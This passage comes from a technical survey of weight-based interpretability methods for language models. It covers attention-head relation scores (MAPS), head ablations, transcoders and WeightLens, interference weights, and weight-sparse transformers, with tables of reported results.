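Many names consist of more than one token, so they have no column of their own. Elhelo and Geva tested whether scores computed from single-token names predict what heads do with longer names, using 11 relations in GPT-2 XL and the two Pythia models. For countries and capitals in Pythia 12B, the correlation with forced attention was 0.94 for single-token names and 0.93 for longer ones. In 53 of 64 comparisons, the correlation for longer names was higher or at most 0.05 lower, and the largest drop was 0.13.

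These results suggest that by the time a head reads the last token of a name, earlier layers have gathered enough information about the name at that position for the same mapping to work. But the correlations for single tokens and longer words were sometimes similar but low. For copying in Pythia 6.9B with normal attention, they were 0.34 and 0.32, respectively. The experiment also used only single-token targets, so it doesn't show that a head can produce a name of several tokens.

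### Removing the highest-scoring heads

A head can write the right token without the model depending on it. Elhelo and Geva therefore gave the models prompts that require a relation, such as "The capital of France is", and set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero at the last position. They removed more and more heads until accuracy reached zero or they hit a limit, which was at most 150 heads in most models and 250 in Llama-3.1 70B. For comparison, they removed the same number of random heads, and also tested the model on other relations with the original heads removed:

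| Model and relation | Heads removed | Accuracy before | After | With random heads removed | Other relations, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B, country to capital | 75 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.89 / 0.90 |
| Pythia 12B, adjective to comparative | 150 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.92 / 0.63 |
| Pythia 12B, copying | 150 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.95 / 0.88 |
| GPT-2 XL, object to category | 99 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.71 / 0.41 |
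| Llama-3.1 70B, copying names | 205 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.97 / 0.83 |
| Llama-3.1 70B, country to language | 133 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.92 / 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1 70B, noun to pronoun | 154 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.93 / 0.92 |

The result for capitals in Pythia 12B is very clear. Removing 75 heads eliminated the model's ability to name capitals and left the other relations unaffected, while removing random heads had little effect. But only 31 heads pass the 15% threshold, so the experiment supports the ranking of heads more than the threshold.

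The other relations are a better comparison than the random heads. Random heads can come from layers that matter little for these prompts, so removing them may do less harm even if the high-scoring heads have no particular connection to the relation. For object categories in GPT-2 XL (a tiger is a kind of animal), removing the high-scoring heads damaged the other relation almost as much as the intended one, so those heads seem to do something more general.

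The effect was often smaller in the Llama models. For pronouns in Llama-3.1 70B, removing the 154 highest-scoring heads changed nothing. The pronoun may instead come from the rest of the model's 5,120 heads or from its feed-forward layers.

### Finding functions without a list of relations

Scoring heads on 20 relations can't reveal functions outside those 20. Dar and colleagues' method of listing the largest entries in a head's matrix can reveal them, but Elhelo and Geva object that embeddings with large norms inflate the entries and that a few source tokens can fill a whole list.

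They therefore choose the source tokens first. For a token with embedding e, they compute

‖W_OV e‖ / ‖e‖,

which measures how much the head lengthens or shortens the embedding. Suppose a head turns the embedding of "Monday", of length 2, into a vector of length 4, and turns the embedding of some odd word fragment, of length 10, into a vector of length 5. If each output points exactly along an unembedding vector of length 1, the largest entries in the two columns are 4 and 5, so a list of the largest entries puts the fragment first. The ratios are 2 for "Monday" and 0.5 for the fragment, which reverses the order.

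MAPS lists the top five targets for each of the 30 tokens with the highest ratios, which gives 150 pairs. In GPT-2 XL, the overlap between such pairs and the largest entries averaged 0.01, measured as shared pairs divided by all distinct pairs. For two lists of 150 pairs, that would mean about three pairs in common.

#### Automatic descriptions

Elhelo and Geva gave the lists to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, and asked it to describe any pattern or say there was none. It described a pattern for 62% of the 2,224 heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B. The share was 60% to 96% in the middle and upper layers, and 20% to 60% in the early and last layers.

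Some heads have functions that nobody would be likely to list in advance. One Pythia head maps "week" to "month", "month" to "year" and "years" to "decade". Another maps historical names to years, such as "Roosevelt" to "1943" and "Confederate" to "1863". A third completes word fragments, such as "inhib" to "inhibition", but it also maps "Relief" to forms of the same word and "prophyl" to "protection". A head in GPT-2 XL maps science fiction and fantasy terms to related ones, such as "Jedi" to "lightsaber" and "Klingon" to "starship".

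To check the descriptions, five graduate students examined the lists for 272 heads. They accepted a pattern only if it covered at least 20 of the 30 source tokens. In 80% of cases, GPT-4o was right about whether there was a pattern. When the students saw a pattern, GPT-4o almost always described one too, and they rated fewer than 2% of those descriptions as poor.

But in 87% of its mistakes, GPT-4o described a pattern that the students couldn't see. If the sample is typical, such mistakes affect about 17% of all heads, or more than a quarter of the heads with a description. The students would then find a pattern in about 47% of heads, not 62%. Even 47% may be somewhat high, because the students could see GPT-4o's descriptions while they judged. There was also a small error in the opposite direction, because Elhelo and Geva treated any answer containing the letters "clear" as finding no pattern.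 This was meant to catch answers like "unclear", but it would also have discarded a description that mentioned "nuclear".

The ratios can also show how specialized a head is. In early layers, the distribution of ratios over the vocabulary is more skewed, so a head affects a few tokens much more than the rest. Heads in later layers act on more tokens but map them to a smaller set of targets.

#### Functions that single tokens cannot express

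MAPS can only find functions that pairs of single tokens can express, which leaves out idioms and positions. A list of nearest tokens can also miss a combined meaning. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a direction that stands for a red apple. If the vocabulary contains only "red" and "apple", the nearest item captures just half of the meaning.

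One method studies the image half of CLIP, a model that maps images and text into the same space, so a head's directions can be compared with whole phrases. The method splits each OV matrix into singular directions and rebuilds each direction from a few phrases. Its algorithm picks the closest phrase, finds what part of the direction that phrase leaves unexplained, and looks for another phrase that fits this remainder and resembles the phrases already chosen. One direction came out as phrases such as "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds". The method needs no images, but it needs a model that can turn any phrase into a vector, and an ordinary language model has ready-made vectors only for single tokens.

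### Surveying where heads attend

The largest gap in MAPS is that it does not analyze the QK matrix. Elhelo and Geva name this as a limitation, along with the omitted value and output biases, and suggest extending the method to find prompts that bring out a particular function of a head. The relation score would be easy to adapt. QK scores are comparable within a row, so one could check, for each destination token, whether the expected source is among the k highest entries in its row. Choosing which vectors to multiply the matrix by is harder, since what a head attends to often depends on the output of earlier heads.

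This problem doesn't arise in the first layer. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) computes first-layer attention from embeddings and position vectors, then compares the result with attention on ordinary text. The position scores alone correctly predicted that one head would attend strongly to the nearest tokens. They failed for another head because it mostly attended to the current token. That head's position scores vary by about 40, but its scores for identical tokens range from about −50 to 100, so the match between tokens outweighs position.

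Heads in later layers are harder to read from raw embeddings. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) studies a language model that fills in masked tokens using the text on both sides. Its induction heads match tokens by their neighbors. For example, one that looks at previous tokens attends from the mask to an earlier token if the same token comes before both. First-layer heads supply these neighbors to the query and the key, so a table of raw embeddings would miss the match. The OV side of one such head is readable, but the copied token has the highest logit for only about one in five source tokens. At k = 1, a copying score of 0.2 would barely pass the 15% threshold in MAPS. That threshold looks low, but it may therefore be sensible, at least for copying.

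A simpler kind of survey lists tokens for queries and keys separately. Yamagiwa and colleagues do this for GPT-2 small by measuring how much of each token's unembedding vector lies in the 64-dimensional space that a head's queries, keys, values or outputs use. They first subtract the average unembedding vector from each token's vector and scale the result to unit length, because they found that this makes less interpretable tokens less prominent. (The ratio in MAPS corrects only for the length of the source vector.) The scores then run from 0 to 1, and a random direction would typically score about 0.29. The lists show which tokens matter to each side of a head, but not which destination tokens attend to which source tokens.

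Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, take the three strongest singular directions of both the QK and OV matrices of every head in Llama 3.2-1B and have a language model describe each direction from texts that activate it. In one head, the second pair of QK directions links words about festivals at the destination with months and holidays at the source, and the OV directions respond to Christmas and Halloween. If "Halloween" appears before "pumpkin", the head can move information about the holiday to the "pumpkin" token. Setting this pair's singular value to zero weakened the attention, as expected from the descriptions. Other directions in the same head concern places, so a single label for the head would be incomplete.

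This survey also has weaknesses, including that it requires running the model on text. Many directions scored zero when Cho and colleagues tested whether each direction's description predicts which texts activate it. They also warn that a high score wouldn't prove a direction meaningful, since earlier work obtained plausible descriptions even for random directions. The published formula leaves out rotary position embeddings, which Llama uses, so the decomposed QK matrix gives exact scores only when the query and key are at the same position. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) also tries to split QK scores into interpretable parts, but it looks for subspaces of several dimensions instead of single directions.

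All these surveys describe individual heads, which may be the wrong unit for some functions. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) instead splits a layer's whole query or key matrix into learned components that can extend over several heads. In one example, two key components in the same layer both respond to opening brackets, quotation marks and other delimiters. If a function is spread over several heads, each head may score too low on it to pass a threshold.

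## Combining token readings with learned features

A list of tokens can describe a component that responds to semicolons, but not one that responds only to semicolons between two references in a citation. To describe such components, researchers learn a large set of features from a model's activations, each meant to respond to one kind of context. They then multiply the features' vectors by the model's weights to see how tokens, features and predictions connect.

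### Replacing a feed-forward layer with features

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, did this with transcoders. A transcoder is a wide network that imitates one feed-forward layer:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec.

Each feature has an encoder vector f_enc, which is a row of W_enc, and a decoder vector f_dec, which is a column of W_dec. These work like a neuron's input and output weights, but training keeps most features at zero on any given text. It minimizes

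‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σ_k z_k,

where MLP(x) is the output of the original layer. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate imitation. The number of features is usually far larger than the width of the stream. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for example, uses transcoders with 163,840 features per layer.

A sparse autoencoder also learns features, but it reconstructs its input activations instead of imitating a layer. If one autoencoder is trained on the residual stream before a feed-forward layer and another on the layer's output, the connection between their features passes through many neurons, so its strength depends on the rest of the text.

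With transcoders, an earlier feature with activation z adds z f_dec to the stream, and a later feature takes the dot product of the stream with its own encoder vector, f'_enc. Normalization aside, the earlier feature therefore contributes

z (f_dec · f'_enc)

to the later one's input. Only z depends on the text. If the dot product is 0.5, an activation of 4 adds 2 to the later feature's input, and an activation of 0 adds nothing. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, similarly used transcoders to make the paths through feed-forward layers and OV matrices linear.

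The same reasoning gives a fixed product for each kind of connection:

| Connection | Product of weights | Factor that depends on the text |
|---|---|---|
| token to feature | W_E^T f_enc | none |
| feature to later feature, same position | f_dec · f'_enc | activation |
| feature to later feature, through a head | f'_enc^T W_OV f_dec | activation × attention weight |
| feature to logits | W_U f_dec | activation |

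Ordinary neurons have such products too, but they are hard to interpret when the neurons are polysemantic.

Dunefsky and colleagues call W_E^T f_enc a de-embedding. The calculation is the same as for a neuron's input weights. For one first-layer feature in GPT-2 small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that it detects Eastern European surnames. The embedding is most of what a first-layer feature receives, so one can read first-layer features through their tokens. One can then follow their connections to later features, whose token lists may make no sense.

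### Identifying a feature without reading the text

To test this approach, Dunefsky and colleagues tried to work out what randomly chosen features in GPT-2 small respond to without looking at any text that activates them. They could use weights and activations, but not see the tokens. For one feature in layer 8 (counting from zero), they took a position where it fired strongly and traced which earlier features contributed:

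| Position | Contributing feature | Tokens found through the weights |
|---|---|---|
| current | first-layer features | semicolons |
| 1 earlier | first-layer feature | years such as "1973" and "1971" |
| 2 earlier | layer-6 feature | surnames, through two first-layer features |
| 6 earlier | first-layer feature | opening parenthesis |

They guessed that the feature fires on semicolons in citations. The text turned out to contain "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", and the other strongly activating examples also matched the guess. The feature's response depends on several positions, so no single list of tokens could have described it.

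The researchers needed activations as well as weights to find out which connections mattered in a particular passage. First-layer activations nearly reveal the hidden tokens, so the researchers left them out of most of the case studies. The method takes attention weights as given and doesn't explain them.

They also studied how GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. Earlier work had traced this to the feed-forward network in layer 10, which receives information about the first year through a head in layer 9. By multiplying feature vectors by that head's OV matrix, they linked the relevant layer-10 features to first-layer features whose top tokens include two-digit numbers. Only 100 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens are two-digit numbers, so this link is unlikely to be chance.

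With fewer than 24 features, the transcoder reproduced this behavior better than the same number of neurons did. But adding the 24th feature, which raised all years about equally, sharply reduced performance. Even the full transcoder did not match the original layer. A reading of a transcoder's weights describes an approximation of the layer, so it can miss something the model uses.

### Selecting tokens automatically: WeightLens

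Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, turned this kind of reading into an automatic method called WeightLens. They applied it to existing transcoders for GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. For each feature, it works as follows:

1. It computes W_E^T f_enc and selects tokens whose scores are outliers, more than 4 standard deviations from the average in GPT-2 and 4.5 in the other models.
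2. It multiplies f_enc by the decoder vectors of all features in earlier layers, selects those that score more than 3 standard deviations from the average, and adds the tokens that already describe them.
3. It runs the model on each candidate token alone and keeps only the tokens that activate the feature.

The description can also include outliers in W_U f_dec, the tokens that the feature promotes. WeightLens has no comparable check for these.

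The third step matters because many of the candidates could be chance results. The Gemma transcoders have about 16,000 features per layer, so if the products followed a normal distribution, about 20 features in each earlier layer would score more than 3 standard deviations above the average by chance. The check uses no collection of texts, but WeightLens still depends on text because training the transcoder requires activations from text.

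#### Two features for "all"

Two Gemma features show why the second step is useful. Both respond to the word "all". Golimblevskaia and colleagues call them L18F8684 and L20F8684, meaning feature 8684 in layer 18 and feature 8684 in layer 20. The two features belong to separate transcoders. The table compares their token lists with what contributed to their activations in the prompt "The team completed all":

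| Feature | Top tokens from the embedding | Contribution of the embedding of "all" | Largest contribution from another feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| L18F8684 | "All", "all", "ALL" | 60.67 | 8.39 |
| L20F8684 | "Penh", "Gaulle", "Permanente" | 8.91 | 8.03, from L18F8684 |

The embedding of "all" drives the layer-18 feature directly, so that feature's token list is correct. The list for the layer-20 feature looks almost random, and none of its three tokens activates the feature. WeightLens instead finds the strong connection from L18F8684 to the layer-20 feature and uses L18F8684's tokens.

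In this prompt, the embedding of "all" contributed slightly more to the layer-20 feature's activation than the layer-18 feature did, so Golimblevskaia and colleagues' conclusion that the layer-20 feature fires because of the layer-18 feature is only part of the explanation. The embedding's contribution can include routes through attention heads, which the token list leaves out. The list is misleading because the encoder vector has larger dot products with "Penh" and "Gaulle" than with "all". Depth alone doesn't cause the problem, because the layer-18 feature is only two layers earlier and its list is readable.

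#### Comparison with descriptions based on activations

The usual way to describe a feature is to show a language model the texts that activate it most. Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared WeightLens with two sets of such descriptions, one from the website Neuronpedia and one from a method called MaxAct*. They scored about 250 Gemma features per layer on three main measures. Clarity is high if texts written to fit the description activate the feature more than ordinary text does. Responsiveness is high if ordinary texts that fit activate it more than other texts. Purity is high if the feature fires only on texts that fit. The averages over the ten layers tested are:

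| Measure | WeightLens | Neuronpedia | MaxAct* |
|---|---|---|---|
| clarity | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| responsiveness | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| purity | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.67 |

WeightLens did best on clarity, perhaps because a description that names exact tokens makes it easy to write text that activates the feature. Its lower purity suggests that many features also respond to contexts that the tokens don't cover. A fourth measure, which tests whether changing the feature changes the model's output as described, averaged only about 0.04 for every method.

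The method also leaves many features undescribed. It found validated tokens for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma and 25.4% in Llama. In Gemma and Llama, the share fell in the middle layers. Activation-based descriptions were also worse for the features that WeightLens couldn't describe, so these features seem harder to describe in general.

Even a validated description can miss a feature's main use. Neuronpedia describes one layer-3 feature as responding to Python code that uses the plotting library matplotlib. WeightLens found "receptor", which activates the feature, including in ordinary text. It also found a connection from an earlier feature for "plots" and "plotted", but discarded those words because neither word activates the feature on its own. The check that removes accidental connections can therefore also remove real ones that need context.

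For features like this, Golimblevskaia and colleagues developed a companion method, CircuitLens, which uses text. It finds the earlier tokens that contribute to an activation through attention heads and hides most of the others from the language model that writes the description. One layer-12 feature fires on nouns with no obvious common topic. The contributing tokens, such as "the", "this" and "former", show that the nouns refer to things already mentioned.

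### Large weights that don't matter

The stray connection to "Penh" is an example of a general problem. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) explain that superposition affects weights as well as features. If a model has more features than coordinates, their vectors can't all be at right angles, so unrelated features have non-zero products. They call such products interference weights.

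Suppose a later feature detects Hebrew text. It reads the direction (1, 0) and has a bias of −2. An earlier feature for Hebrew letters writes (1, 0), and an unrelated one for cricket scores writes (0.6, 0.8). Both have activations of at most 3:

| Earlier feature | Weight to the later feature | Highest input, including bias | Later feature's activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrew letters | 1 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 |
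| cricket scores | 0.6 | 1.8 − 2 = −0.2 | 0 |

Cricket scores alone never activate the later feature, so the weight of 0.6 between cricket and Hebrew can matter only in a text that contains both, although its size suggests a substantial connection.

Anthropic's 2025 paper *Circuit Tracing* replaces a model's feed-forward layers with a transcoder whose features can write to several layers. In the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku, many weights between features went unused over millions of tokens because the features they connect were never active together. Tracing one prompt at a time avoids most of these weights, since inactive features contribute nothing, but each trace describes the model's behavior only on that prompt.

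To get a general description, the researchers corrected the weights with statistics on which features are active together. Their measure, target-weighted expected residual attribution, averages the earlier feature's contribution over many texts and gives more weight to places where the later feature is strongly active. If cricket scores and Hebrew text never occur together, the corrected weight between their features is zero. As Golimblevskaia and colleagues point out, the result depends on the dataset and can differ greatly from the original weight. A real connection that matters only in rare texts may disappear if the dataset lacks those texts.

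Discarding small weights doesn't work well, though it would be simpler. Olah and colleagues trained toy models to represent 128 features in 16 coordinates, and they knew which connections the models were supposed to learn. In these models, the useful weights and the interference weights overlapped in size.

#### Interference in a token table

A later Anthropic study, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found the same problem in a trained language model. The model has one layer, a stream of 256 coordinates and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. It has no normalization, so the direct table W_U W_E is exact. In the column for "IN", the largest entry is for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so the entry can only make predictions worse. Training left it in place because other parts of the model outweigh it, so it hardly changes the probabilities.

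The researchers measured how much each weight changes the model's output probabilities and whether removing it raises or lowers the loss. When they sorted the entries for "IN" by their effect on the probabilities, "T" came first and "E" second. Both are sensible continuations, with "E" completing "ACETYLCHOLINE". The effect of "utions" was about a thousand times smaller than that of the top entries. Most of the highest-ranked weights were helpful, though sorting by effect does not remove every harmful one.

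One feature's token list was wrong in a different way. The feature fires strongly only on newlines and weakly on some other whitespace. In its list of direct inputs, the newline token had a small positive score, while the whitespace tokens had the most negative scores. The largest positive scores came from positions in the text, but an opposite contribution through attention cancelled their variation. No cutoff would have made this list describe when the feature fires.

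Raw weights are sometimes accurate. For example, a feature for Chinese text had its largest output weights on Chinese punctuation and parts of Chinese characters. But a reader can't tell from the size of the weights whether a list of tokens is accurate or misleading.

Writing out all connections between tokens, positions, features and logits turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million weights. Removing the 70% with the least effect increased the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% increased it by 0.1. The remaining 15% would still be about 50 million weights, roughly 17 times the original model's parameter count. Filtering out interference makes individual connections easier to trust, but the whole model is still too large to read.

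### Training models with mostly zero weights

Another option is to train a model whose weights are easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and forced most weights to zero by keeping only the largest entries in each matrix after each training step. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

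In a sparse model, where most weights are zero, the axes of the residual stream are not arbitrary, because rotating the stream would make most of those weights nonzero. Each neuron can also read only a few coordinates, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many of them.

To test whether this helps, Gao and colleagues used 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model that could still do it when everything else was replaced with its average activation. The sparse model's circuits were about one sixteenth the size of those in a dense (ordinary) model with a similar loss.

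One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit takes two steps:

| Part of the model | Double quote | Single quote | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| first neuron in layer 0 | positive | positive | becomes the key, so a head in layer 10 attends to the quote |
| second neuron in layer 0 | positive | negative | becomes the value, which determines the closing quote |

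The layer-10 head copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The whole circuit uses nine of the 41 weights that connect its parts to the rest of the model. Someone could plausibly trace the circuit from the weights without knowing the task.

In another circuit, a head tracks how deeply a Python list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the text so far. This suggests that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. Gao and colleagues confirmed the prediction, and long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. However, the parts of this circuit have about 1,500 connections in all, and the researchers doubt that anyone could trace it without data from the task.

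#### When does a single weight matter?

A circuit shows what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do something else in other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tried to describe when single weights in feed-forward layers matter across ordinary text. They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short conditions that might describe those places, such as "the current token is a number".

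They tested each condition by removing the weight everywhere, then restoring it only where the condition holds, and separately only where it doesn't. Suppose removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.010. If restoring it only where the condition holds leaves an increase of 0.001, that recovers 90% of the effect. If restoring it only elsewhere leaves an increase of 0.008, that recovers 20%. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8. A weight counts as interpretable if its best condition scores at least 0.75 and holds at no more than half of all positions.

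The table gives the share of non-zero weights that passed, first on the text used to write the conditions and then reliably across ten samples of new text:

| Model | Same text | Reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| sparse model by Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| second sparse model, trained on stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| dense version of the second model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

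The abstract gives a range of 12% to 31% for sparse models, which matches neither column. The difference between sparse and dense models is clearer than the exact shares, which varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the conditions. Most weights in the sparse models still failed. Some may depend on meaning or longer stretches of text, which these conditions can't express well.

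Most conditions used only the current token, and for many weights that was enough. One exception was a weight from the string-closing circuit that makes a closing quote less likely while a string is still open. For this weight, the best condition limited to the current token scored −0.98, while the best condition that could also use the eight tokens before it scored 0.83.

A negative score is worse than an incomplete description, because it means the weight did harm where the condition held and helped elsewhere. The same quotation-mark token can open or close a string, so even an accurately computed list of tokens can't separate the two uses.

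The example also helps separate two reasons token readings fail. In a dense model, a token list might be unreadable because of superposition, and methods like ROTATE try to fix this by splitting a neuron into clearer parts. In this example, the weight already has a simple role, which a short rule can describe if it can include earlier tokens. Splitting the weight further wouldn't help a reader who considers only single tokens.

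#### The cost of sparse training

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. They haven't scaled sparse models beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping them interpretable, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

They therefore also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps, called bridges, that translate activations between the two. They found a coordinate in the sparse model that distinguishes single from double quotes. For a double-quoted string, they changed this coordinate as if the string had begun with a single quote, then translated the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should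 end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both experiments used a dense model with only four layers.
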